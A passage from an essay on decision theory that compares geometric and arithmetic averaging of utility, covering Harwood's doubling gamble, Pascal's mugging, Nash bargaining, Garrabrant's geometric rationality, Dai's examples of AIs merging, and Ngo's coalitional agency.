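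Harwood therefore needs a measure of goodness that supports ratios, since multiplying values makes sense only if one world can be twice as good as another. Counting lives provides such a measure, but a scale with an arbitrary zero, like the one in the three cities example, does not.

### Doubling or destroying the world

Harwood's most persuasive case is a lottery with a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe, now and in the future, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. If the present value is 1, the arithmetic average is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, so an arithmetic averager accepts. The geometric average is 2^0.51 × 0^0.49 = 0, so a geometric averager refuses. The economist Tyler Cowen asked the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried a version of this question, and Bankman-Fried said he would take the gamble.

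Someone who averages arithmetically and accepts the offer once should accept it every time it is repeated. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 per cent. Most people would find this appalling, and it is a good reason to doubt that we should maximise expected goodness.

The intuition against taking the 51 per cent gamble is a weaker reason to choose the geometric average, because a geometric averager would refuse even a 99.9999 per cent chance of doubling. Someone who used the square root that Gabriel Cramer proposed for money would also refuse the 51 per cent gamble, but would accept once the chance of doubling, p, exceeded about 71 per cent, where p√2 = 1. If our intuition is only that 51 per cent is too low, many rules less extreme than Harwood's are consistent with it.

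Harwood also imagines a wizard who is about to curse a planet of one million happy people. They can choose to stay at one million for ever or have the wizard toss a coin every generation. Heads makes the next generation 50 per cent larger, and tails makes it 40 per cent smaller. After 100 generations of coin tosses, the expected population is about 132 million, but a typical population is about 5,000. After 300 generations, the expected population exceeds two trillion, and the typical one is less than a single person. This is Peters's coin game with people instead of dollars. Because populations compound, the argument from long-run growth applies more naturally here than to most moral decisions.

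Harwood goes further and says that maximising long-run growth minimises the risk of extinction. This isn't true in general, because growth and safety can be different aims, as they were for Ziemba's investors. If the coin multiplied the population by 1.6 or 0.7, its geometric average would be about 1.06, so a geometric averager would choose it over staying at one million. Yet 39 tails in a row would leave fewer than one person, and staying at one million carries no such risk.

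The strongest general argument for Harwood's view is that when humanity gambles with the whole earth, it has no other earths to share its losses with. Peters's players, by contrast, could each get close to the arithmetic average by pooling their winnings, and even partial sharing helps. If the winners in his coin game pass half their gains to the losers, the multipliers become 1.25 and 0.85. Their arithmetic average is still 1.05, but the geometric average rises from 0.95 to 1.03, so geometric averagers would now accept the gamble.

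Wilkinson points out that how well the world goes normally depends on many separate decisions by different people, and that maximising expected value is a good policy for all of them together. This is a good reply for ordinary moral choices, such as which charity to support, because some donors' successes offset others' losses, but it doesn't help with a single gamble on which everything depends.

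### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is the philosophers' name for an offer in which you pay a small cost for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. An arithmetic averager should accept any such offer if the prize is large enough. Let u₀ be your present utility, δ the cost, Δ the prize and p the chance of winning it. The arithmetic averager accepts when

Δ > δ(1 − p)/p,

and the geometric averager when (u₀ + Δ)^p (u₀ − δ)^(1−p) > u₀, which rearranges to

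Δ > u₀ (u₀/(u₀ − δ))^((1−p)/p) − u₀.

The required prize grows in proportion to the odds against winning in the arithmetic case, but exponentially with those odds in the geometric case. The table gives the prize needed when u₀ is 100.

| Chance of winning | Cost | Prize needed, arithmetic | Prize needed, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 | about 170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 999 | about 2.29 million |
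| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | about 4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 49,950 | about 5 × 10³⁰² |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99,900 | no prize is enough |

A geometric averager is much harder to mug, but a mugger who can promise any prize at all will still succeed unless he asks for everything she has. The logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, which is also why Thorp could construct a St Petersburg game that defeats it. A bounded utility function does set a limit, because past some point no prize adds enough utility. Harwood doesn't think this solves the problem either. A mugging can still work if our present utility is low compared with the bound, and he thinks that assuming we are already near the bound shows a lack of imagination about how good the world could be.

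Some philosophers think we should accept offers like these. Wilkinson defends Fanaticism, the view that for any tiny probability and any sure good, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against Fanaticism are untenable if we try to satisfy them in every case. If they are right, the geometric averager's reluctance is no advantage.

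### Saving 1,000 people

Suppose that only 1,000 people are left on earth. Option A gives a 51 per cent chance that they all survive and a 49 per cent chance that they all die. Under option B, 500 of them, chosen at random, survive for certain and the rest die. The expected number of survivors is 510 for A and 500 for B, while the geometric averages are 0 and 500. The geometric averager therefore chooses B.

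Each of the 1,000 people has a 51 per cent chance of living under A and a 50 per cent chance under B. If they voted out of self-interest before the random draw, they would all vote for A. The vote illustrates the economist John Harsanyi's 1953 argument that rational people who didn't know what place in society they would occupy would choose whatever maximised expected utility. Harwood answers in *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* that such thought experiments can mislead, and that B isn't obviously wrong when these are the last people alive.

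The case for B is that human extinction would be a further loss on top of 1,000 deaths. An arithmetic averager can account for this loss by changing how she values the outcomes, without changing how she averages them. If she values the survival of all 1,000 at 1, the survival of 500 at 0.6 and extinction at 0, she prefers B by 0.6 to 0.51.

If extinction isn't at stake, the geometric averager's choice is hard to defend. In an example Harwood takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, you can save one randomly chosen person out of 1,000 for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving all of them. The gamble raises each person's chance of living from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But the geometric average of lives saved is 1 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble, so a geometric averager rejects the option that everyone at risk would choose. Harwood calls this an important criticism of his rule.

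The verdict changes if we also count people who are in no danger. With a million of them, the sure option leaves 1,000,001 people alive, and the gamble has a geometric average of about 1,000,010. The geometric averager now takes the gamble, although nothing has changed for the 1,000. This happens because the two averages nearly coincide when the stakes are small compared with the total. If u₀ is the starting total and δᵢ the gain or loss in outcome i,

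∏ᵢ (1 + δᵢ/u₀)^pᵢ ≈ 1 + Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ/u₀,

so the geometric averager accepts roughly when the expected gain is positive. In the choice between A and B, she would switch to A once she counted a little over 12,000 people who weren't at risk. Harwood's rule therefore can't tell her what to do until someone has settled whom to count.

### The trouble with zero

Any chance of zero utility makes the whole product zero, so a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 99 per cent chance of doubling the population ties with one where those probabilities are swapped. This violates a very weak principle that Wilkinson calls Stochastic Dominance, which implies that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one, with nothing else changed, improves a lottery.

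The ties could also arise in every decision. A careful reasoner assigns at least a tiny probability to total catastrophe whatever she does. All her options would then score zero, so the rule would give her no guidance.

Harwood proposes a repair. Replace each zero with a small positive number ε, take the ratio of the two geometric averages, and see what happens to it as ε shrinks. Suppose one gamble yields ε with probability p and a otherwise, and another yields ε with probability q and b otherwise. The ratio of their averages is

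(a^(1−p) / b^(1−q)) × ε^(p−q).

If p is smaller than q, the ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the first gamble is better whatever a and b are. If p equals q, ε cancels out and the gamble with the larger prize is better. The repaired rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of a zero outcome, and to use the geometric average of the other outcomes only to break ties.

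This restores independence, since two options with an equal chance of zero no longer tie automatically, but continuity still fails. Harwood compares cutting the population to 0.1 per cent of its size for certain with a gamble that has a 10^(−100,000) chance of extinction and otherwise makes the population arbitrarily large. The repaired rule favours the certain loss of 999 people in every thousand. It also favours accepting any loss short of extinction in exchange for any reduction in the chance of extinction, however small. Continuity would require some mixture of extinction and the enormous population to be exactly as good as the certain loss, but no mixture of the two is.

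Wilkinson considers it absurd for any rule to give such priority to small differences in probability. The repaired rule ranks a 50.0001 per cent chance of a tiny amount of value above a 50 per cent chance of an astronomical amount, when both options otherwise yield zero. This sensitivity is also a practical drawback, because we can seldom estimate probabilities so precisely.

If we instead stopped ε from shrinking and treated the worst outcome as worth some small fixed amount, continuity would hold. In the doubling gamble, if destruction left a hundredth of the world's value, a geometric averager would accept once the chance of doubling exceeded about 87 per cent. If it left a millionth, she would accept only above about 95 per cent. Her choice would then depend heavily on the value assigned to the worst outcome, and the rule gives no way to choose that value.

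One traditional test of how bad it is to violate continuity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain. Harwood cites Johan Gustafsson's *Money-pump Arguments* for the claim that people who violate the other axioms can be exploited this way, whereas someone who violates continuity can only be made worse off with a probability as close to 1 as we like. For example, the person who accepts the reduced population is almost certain to do worse than if she had gambled. A commenter under *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* replied that this loss is still not certain, and that the argument is compelling only to people who already accept a weaker form of continuity.

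Harwood regards the violation as no worse than giving in to Pascal's mugging. In his view, the arithmetic averager is fanatical about gaining enormous amounts and the geometric averager is fanatical about avoiding zero, so both accept almost certain losses. But a geometric averager has both failings, because she too will accept an almost certain loss for a remote chance of a large enough prize if the loss leaves her utility above zero. Tiny risks of total loss are also far more common than offers of astronomical prizes.

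### Negative values and added constants

Some lives seem to contain more suffering than the good in them can make up for, and a world full of such lives would be worse than an empty one. If the empty world has a value of zero, that world has a negative value, and the geometric average no longer gives a usable ranking. For instance, averaging a positive and a negative value with equal weight means taking the square root of a negative number. The result isn't a real number, so we can't say whether it is more or less than 5.

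One way to make every utility positive is to add a constant to each. This works only if there is a worst possible outcome, and the size of the constant affects which option ranks highest. Another is to replace each utility u with eᵘ, which is always positive. But the geometric average of eᵘ ranks lotteries exactly as the arithmetic average of u does, so this returns to maximising expected utility. One commenter on Harwood's post concluded that geometric averaging suits utility understood as wealth, while arithmetic averaging suits welfare or strength of desire, which have no obvious lower limit.

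Adding even a small constant to every outcome can reverse a choice. The geometric averager who preferred a sure 5 to the coin that pays 1 or 16 would switch to the coin if the constant were more than 9/7, or about 1.3.

Wilkinson gives a reason to think the position of zero shouldn't matter in ethics. He assumes totalism, the view that one world is better than another if it contains more total value. On the usual version of this view, we can compare differences in value, but there is no absolute zero. A rule that needs one therefore relies on facts about value that aren't part of the moral theory. Wilkinson uses this argument to defend the principle that multiplying all values by the same positive number shouldn't change our choices. Geometric averaging satisfies that principle, but the argument applies equally to adding a constant, which can change which option geometric averaging favours.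 Harwood could answer that a world with nobody in it is a natural zero. That seems reasonable when we are counting people, but for welfare it brings back the problem of worlds worse than nothing.

### Background independence

Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence requires that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries never changes which lottery is better. The fixed value can represent anything our choice doesn't affect. He defends the principle with a version of an argument that Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit used against average utilitarianism, the view that we should make average welfare as high as possible. On that view, whether you should have a child depends on whether the child would be happier than the average person who ever lived, so you would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit thought it absurd that Egyptology could bear on such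 a decision.

The same problem arises for lotteries. Suppose you must choose between a safe and a risky way of helping people today, and you care about the total value of history. If Background Independence fails, then in some cases the risky option is better if life in ancient Egypt went well and worse if it went badly, even though your choice can't affect ancient Egypt.

In Harwood's own example, two million people leave a dying planet in two fleets of a million each, and the fleets lose contact with each other. In one fleet, debris puts 500,000 people at risk. The captain can save 40,000 of them for certain, or try a plan with a 10 per cent chance of saving all 500,000 and a 90 per cent chance of saving none. By the arithmetic average, the risky plan is better whether or not the other fleet still exists. The geometric averages are as follows.

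| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Other fleet destroyed | 540,000 | about 536,000 |
| Other fleet intact | 1,540,000 | about 1,544,000 |

A captain who averages geometrically should therefore choose the safe plan if the other fleet has perished and the risky plan if it is intact. Since he doesn't know which is true, he has to average over that uncertainty too, and he should choose the risky plan if he thinks the other fleet has more than about a 76 per cent chance of being intact. Harwood admits that it seems absurd for the captain's decision about the people in front of him to depend on conditions hundreds of light years away, and that the problem isn't confined to space travel. If distant aliens have moral value, a geometric averager might have reason to spend large sums on astrobiology before deciding what to do on earth.

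Harwood nevertheless defends the result. A conservationist protecting a colony of rare parrots might reasonably take different risks after learning of another large colony hundreds of miles away. We might become more careful if an oracle told us we were alone in the universe, and feel freer to take risks if it told us there were many civilisations like ours. Losing 100 people is a greater tragedy if they are the last 100 than if billions remain. Harwood thinks these judgements make sense because we care about proportional losses.

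The examples are appealing, but an arithmetic averager can agree with all of them. The second colony of parrots matters because it determines whether the species will survive the loss of the first. Someone who values the species as well as the individual birds will see that more is at stake when there is only one colony, and can then average arithmetically. Harwood says that the oracle's answer can't affect an expected value maximiser's decisions, but this is true only if the maximiser thinks the values of the civilisations add together.

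He is more convincing when he says that other rules share this problem. Wilkinson agrees that expected utility theory also violates Background Independence if utility is a curved function of total value. Harwood adds that every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is bounded and so must be curved. That is too strong, because the theorem allows unbounded utility when lotteries have finitely many outcomes.

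The geometric averager at least avoids another difficulty that Wilkinson raises. Someone who rejects Fanaticism but keeps Background Independence will sometimes prefer a risky option while she is uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley, even though she knows she would not prefer it after learning the facts, whatever they were. This cannot happen to a geometric averager whose totals are all positive. Her expected logarithm under uncertainty is a weighted average of the expected logarithms she would calculate for each possible past. If the safe option is better for every possible past, it is therefore also better when she doesn't know which past is real, and research into the Indus Valley is worth doing for her only if it might change her choice.

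The geometric averager's dependence on background value also undermines Harwood's best case. In *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, he presents the 51 per cent gamble as a chance of creating a second earth at the risk of losing this one, and stipulates that there is no other life in the universe. Without that stipulation, the rule can favour the gamble. Suppose distant civilisations that will never know of the earth contain 25 times as much value as it does. The gamble then has a geometric average of 27^0.51 × 25^0.49, or about 26.001, compared with 26 for leaving things alone, so the geometric averager would accept a 49 per cent chance of destroying the earth.

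## How does bargaining combine conflicting interests within one agent?

### Nash's bargaining problem

Geometric averaging needs a zero point, which utility lacks. In bargaining, each party's zero point is what that party would get without a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) studied two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other without the other's consent. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and asked how much each should expect to gain.

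Nash gave each of two people a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and set it to zero at the outcome where they don't cooperate. Every possible agreement is then a point on a graph, with one person's gain along each axis. The two can also agree to let chance decide between any two agreements, so every point on the straight line between those agreements is available too.

Nash imposed three conditions on the solution. It must be Pareto optimal, since rational bargainers wouldn't settle for one agreement when another was better for both. If the graph looks the same with the two people swapped, they must gain equally, because they are equally skilled bargainers. And if they would choose some agreement from a large set, they must still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Economists call this last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different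 from the independence axiom about mixing lotteries.

The units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so changing them mustn't affect the choice either. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these requirements. It chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two fallbacks.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, with gains of 1 + a and 1 + b where a + b is positive, the bargainers could mix in a small chance t of it, and the product would become (1 + ta)(1 + tb). For small t this is about 1 + t(a + b), which is more than 1, so the original product would not have been the largest. All the options therefore lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The next step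 is to add imaginary options until they fill a large square on that side of the line, symmetrical between the two people. Symmetry and Pareto optimality pick out (1, 1) in the square, and removing the imaginary options leaves the choice unchanged.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists what each item is worth to each of them. In the four trades below, Jack hands over the pen, the toy and the knife.

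| Bill gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Book, whip, bat | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Book, whip, bat, ball | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| All five goods | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |

The product is largest in the third trade, where Bill keeps only the box. The first two trades tie for the largest sum, although Jack gains nothing from the first. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by twenty doesn't change either man's preferences. Every product in the table becomes twenty times larger, so the third trade still has the largest product, but the largest sum now comes from giving Jack all nine goods.

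Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of reasonable axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide one unit of utility however they like. Both solutions give them half each. If Ben can then no longer get more than half, Nash's solution stays the same, because they would not have chosen any of the lost options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to two thirds for Ann and one third for Ben, because the most Ben can hope for has halved. People disagree about which solution is fairer, and this can't be settled mathematically.

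### Weights become shares

Parties need not count equally. In the weighted version of Nash's rule, each gain has an exponent, and the exponents add up to 1. The parties can also be interests of a single person. Suppose someone has nine free hours and cares about two things, volunteering with weight 2/3 and writing a novel with weight 1/3. Each interest gains in proportion to the time it gets, and t is the fraction of the time that goes to volunteering. The weighted sum is

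(2/3)t + (1/3)(1 − t) = 1/3 + t/3,

which keeps rising until t = 1. All nine hours go to volunteering, and they would still do so if the weights were 51 and 49 per cent. The weighted product is

t^(2/3) × (1 − t)^(1/3).

Its logarithm has zero slope when (2/3)/t = (1/3)/(1 − t), so t = 2/3. The agent spends six hours volunteering and three on the novel. The same algebra explains why Kelly's gambler splits his capital among the possible winners in proportion to their probabilities.

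Most people divide their time more like the product than the sum, but this is weak evidence that they multiply, because maximising a sum also produces a compromise if each interest has diminishing returns. A weighted sum of the square roots of time gives volunteering 80 per cent, and a weighted sum of the logarithms gives it exactly two thirds. An expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility for each activity would therefore plan the same nine hours as someone who multiplies. The two rules lead to different choices only when the person chooses among lotteries.

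### Garrabrant's reading of the product

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, counts Nash bargaining among his geometric techniques because the weights can be read as probabilities. Behind a veil of ignorance, you don't know which party you will turn out to be. If wⱼ is your probability of being party j, the weighted product is the geometric expectation of your expected utility, taken over your uncertainty about who you are. Harsanyi (1953) used the same veil but took the arithmetic average.

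Garrabrant's argument for the geometric version starts from the information each rule requires. A utilitarian who maximises average utility needs a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility. An egalitarian who maximises the utility of the worst-off person needs a scale and a zero point for each person. Garrabrant sees some hope of settling the probabilities and zero points but none of settling the scales, and the geometric version doesn't need scales because it maximises a product.

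Maximising the weighted product also reconciles the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. If we rescale everyone's utility so that each party gets exactly 1 from the option with the highest weighted product, both rules choose that option. By the reasoning in Nash's proof, no option then has a weighted average above 1, so none can give every party more than 1. For Bill and Jack, this means dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. But the scale is chosen to produce the agreement, so the result won't persuade a utilitarian who thinks we can compare people's welfare directly.

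Garrabrant's formal definition of geometric rationality ranks lotteries by the weighted product of the parties' expected utilities. It also requires each utility function to take values in a fixed interval, the bottom of which serves as Nash's fallback.

The parties can also be possible actions. Thompson sampling, which Garrabrant also counts as a geometric technique, is a method for learning which of several slot machines pays best. One can derive it by giving each machine an advocate who wants only to have that machine played, and whose weight is the current probability that the machine is the best one. Maximising the weighted product then means playing each machine with a probability equal to its advocate's weight. Maximising a weighted sum would mean always playing the favourite, which might never reveal that another machine was better. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* works through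 this derivation and points out that it is odd for the advocates to value being chosen instead of money. The proportional result depends on giving them that goal.

### Why such an agent may prefer to toss a coin

Ann and Ben, in the earlier example, were indifferent between two outcomes and strictly preferred a coin toss to either. The general reason is an inequality. Write a and b for the parties' utilities in two outcomes, all positive, and G for the weighted product. Since a weighted geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic one,

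G(a)/G(a + b) ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ/(aⱼ + bⱼ), and G(b)/G(a + b) ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ bⱼ/(aⱼ + bⱼ).

The two right-hand sides add up to 1, so G(a) + G(b) ≤ G(a + b). Halving both sides shows that a fair toss between the two outcomes scores at least as much as the average of their scores. It scores strictly more unless one outcome gives every party the same multiple of what the other gives them. So when two outcomes have equal scores but favour different parties, the toss scores higher than either.

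Wei Dai found a case where parties need this preference before they can reach any agreement. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations in the same position. The corporations can trade, and bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

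Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, considers one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war. Suppose a merged AI would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 94 per cent chance of reaching the staple goal if it tried that instead. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will pursue paperclips. The staple-maker can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge.

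Let the merged AI instead pursue paperclips with probability q and staples otherwise. The product of the two expected utilities is

0.95q × 0.94(1 − q) = 0.893 × q(1 − q).

The product of the two goals' chances of success is zero if the AI commits to either goal, and largest at q = ½, where the paperclip-maker has a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple-maker 47 per cent. The success rates only multiply q(1 − q) by a constant, so a fair coin would still maximise the product even if the rates differed greatly.

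A fair coin is right only if the two AIs are about equally strong. If the paperclip-maker would have a 60 per cent chance of winning on its own and the staple-maker 20 per cent, subtracting these fallbacks moves q to about 0.71, and both still gain from the merger.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum can't strictly prefer any of these coins. If the weights exactly cancel the difference in success rates, it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and every toss between them, and even the smallest new piece of evidence makes it choose one product outright. The AIs could avoid this by tossing a trusted coin first and then building an ordinary expected utility maximiser for the winner. That AI would satisfy every axiom, but the pair's earlier preference for tossing the coin would still violate independence, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out before handing over its resources.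 An AI that already holds both parties' resources and tosses the coin itself avoids the risk of the loser backing out.

In Dai's other example, two AIs disagree about the combination to a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure of its own guess. Separately, each would try its guess, expecting 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their probabilities would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from it, and try neither. The original AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

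The merger failed because it replaced the two parties' beliefs with one average. Suppose the merged AI instead evaluates each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and credits each party with the result of its own guess. Trying both guesses then gives each party 2.7, compared with 2 for leaving the safe alone. The sum and the product both favour trying, so multiplication isn't what solves the problem.

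### Harsanyi's case for adding

The best argument for summing utilities is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, two years after his argument from the veil of ignorance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider it a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. The theorem has three premises. The first two are that each individual's evaluation of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group's does too. The third, Ex-Ante Pareto, says that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. Given these premises, the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

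Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Ben both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Ben. Let *x* be the group's value for the outcome where Ann gets the apple and Ben gets the strawberry, on a scale where two coconuts are worth 0 and two bananas are worth 1. They then compare two coin tosses.

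| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Ben | Coconuts for both |
| Toss 2 | Apple for Ann, coconut for Ben | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Ben |

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of the apple and Ben an even chance of the strawberry. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good for the group. Toss 1 is worth ½x, because the group maximises expected utility. In Toss 2, Ben gets a coconut on heads whatever Ann gets, so the group's value for that outcome depends only on Ann's utility and equals a times some weight w. The tails outcome is similarly worth s times some weight v. Toss 2 is therefore worth ½aw + ½sv, and so

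x = aw + sv.

A geometrically rational group agrees that the tosses are equally good, since each gives Ann an expected utility of a/2 and Ben s/2. The group satisfies Ex-Ante Pareto as long as every party has positive weight and positive expected utility. It departs from Harsanyi where his proof uses Independence to value Toss 2 at the average of its two outcomes. Each outcome leaves someone with a coconut, so the product of utilities is zero, but the toss gives both people positive expected utility, so the product of expected utilities is positive.

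Anyone who accepts Ex-Ante Pareto and thinks a group should satisfy independence has to add up the members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond rejected independence for groups in 1967, for much the same reason as Machina's mother of two would: a coin toss that gives each person a chance can be fairer than either of its results. Others keep independence but reject Ex-Ante Pareto, accepting the Pareto condition only when outcomes are certain. That position doesn't suit voluntary mergers, because the parties would have no reason to turn down an agreement that improves all their prospects.

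The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and for Dai's AIs no weights are acceptable to both parties unless they produce an exact tie. Defenders of weighted sums can reply that such cases are unusual. They arise when the best available trade-offs between the parties form a straight line, so that each unit one party gives up gains the other the same amount. If the trade-offs form an outward curve instead, a sum with suitable weights picks a compromise without tossing a coin, and the merged agent can be an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

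### Finding weights for any efficient agreement

For any Pareto optimal agreement in which every party has positive utility, there are weights that make the agreement the product's best choice. Suppose the agreement gives party j a utility of vⱼ. Because the set of options is convex, some weights hⱼ make the agreement a best choice for the sum, though perhaps not the only one. These are its Harsanyi weights. If they are all positive, the product needs the weights

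wⱼ = hⱼvⱼ / Σₖ hₖvₖ.

Each party's weight in the product is proportional to its Harsanyi weight times its utility. To see why this works, take any other option, with utilities uⱼ. The geometric average of the ratios uⱼ/vⱼ can't exceed their arithmetic average, so

∏ⱼ (uⱼ/vⱼ)^wⱼ ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ(uⱼ/vⱼ) = Σⱼ hⱼuⱼ / Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ ≤ 1.

The last step holds because the agreement has the highest weighted sum. Both inequalities become equalities only if uⱼ = vⱼ for every party, so only the agreement maximises the product.

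When Ann and Ben divide a cake and each values it in proportion to size, every division has the same equally weighted sum of utilities. Maximising that sum therefore can't explain why they settled on 70 per cent for Ann, but maximising the product with weights of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben can. Small changes in the product's weights move the division gradually, whereas a small change in nearly equal weights in the sum can move the whole cake from one person to the other. For Bill and Jack, equal weights in the product correspond to a sum in which each unit of Jack's utility counts 2.4 times as much as each unit of Bill's.

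Any efficient bargain that benefits everyone, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, maximises a weighted product of the parties' gains for some choice of weights, so using a product doesn't rule these agreements out. But we calculate those weights from an agreement we have already chosen, so the result helps the parties choose an agreement only when something else fixes the weights in advance.

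A weighted sum of the square roots of the parties' utilities can also single out any such agreement, with different weights, so the result isn't unique to the logarithm. We still need Nash's reason for multiplying, because changing one party's units can change which agreement maximises a sum of square roots.

### Teams of teams

If a team of bargainers behaves like one agent, perhaps it can join a larger team and bargain again. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries this and finds that the answer generally differs from the one its members would reach in a single large bargain. The trouble comes from the fallbacks. A bargain between two teams multiplies

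(team B's score − B's fallback) × (team C's score − C's fallback),

and each team's score is itself a product over its members. If both team fallbacks were zero, this would be one long product over everybody. Otherwise, extra terms appear when we multiply it out, and they change which option wins.

Suppose teams B and C have two members each, and a joint project would yield 12 units of utility to share among the four. Anyone working alone gets nothing. Without the project, B's members would get 2 each by working together, while C's would get nothing. A single bargain among all four people, with working alone as the fallback, gives them 3 each. Suppose instead that the teams bargain with each other, the fallback is going without the project, and each team's score is the product of its members' utilities. B's members then get about 3.56 each and C's about 2.44.

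Even that answer depends on how we write the scores. Taking the square root of each team's product wouldn't change what the team prefers, but the bargain would then give B's members 4 each and C's members 2. This can't happen with an expected utility maximiser, because its utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit, and changing those doesn't affect the outcome of Nash's rule. A team that violates independence has no such scale. Any increasing function of its score represents its preferences over lotteries equally well, so we have to choose one before we can apply Nash's rule.

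The post also considers dividing an agent into ever smaller interests. Ten parties might each care only about the quantity of one good, such as dollars, bananas or pearls. If each action produces only one good and the parties have equal weight, the agent will choose each action with a probability of one tenth, however much more productive some of them are. Garrabrant warns of the same danger and thinks an agent should add utilities within some groups of interests and multiply only between groups. The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on how its interests are grouped.

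### Agents as coalitions

Others have also hoped that one theory could cover people, their inner parts and the groups they form. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical account in which agents consist of other agents of the same type, at every level. It rejects accounts in which agents vote and the result is merely a contract. The arithmetic of teams suggests that Nash bargaining among expected utility maximisers doesn't meet the same-type requirement, because the teams it produces are not expected utility maximisers.

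The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 that we think of every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. His earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, presents the idea as an alternative to the view that AIs' goals will become more unified as the AIs grow more intelligent, until they serve one simple aim. Ngo objects to a merged agent that maximises the sum of the parties' utilities because it has no separate mechanism for respecting each party's interests. He also objects that the parties must reveal their utilities to one another and may lie about them.

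This second objection applies to Nash's product as well. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a cake. Ann's utility equals her share, and Ben's is the square root of his. Nash's rule gives Ben one third of the cake, but if he pretends that his utility also equals his share, he gets half. Nash ruled out such deception by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences. That may be reasonable for parts of one mind, but Ngo doesn't think we should take it for granted.

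Ngo suggests that the parties bargain over a procedure for making decisions rather than over the decisions themselves, because they can't foresee every situation they will face. The procedure should give no party a reason to cheat, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. For more complex agents, he imagines internal prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for the right to carry out plans, and votes on values. These are suggestions about where to look for a theory, and he describes the work as vague and tentative.

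Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a more precise model. They represent an agent as a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the outcomes the agent favours. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, a choice they base on how neural networks are trained. A coalition can average its members' distributions in the ordinary way, or it can raise each distribution to the power of a weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own.

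Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging cannot benefit some members of a coalition without harming others, but that multiplication can benefit every member, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose two agents each give a shared favourite 80 per cent. The first gives 19 per cent to outcome A and 1 per cent to B, and the second does the reverse. Multiplying with equal weights gives the favourite about 90 per cent and A and B about 5 per cent each, which raises each agent's expected utility from about −0.54 to −0.51. Ordinary averaging would leave the favourite at 80 per cent, raise each agent's least favoured outcome to 10 per cent, and lower both expected utilities to about −0.81.

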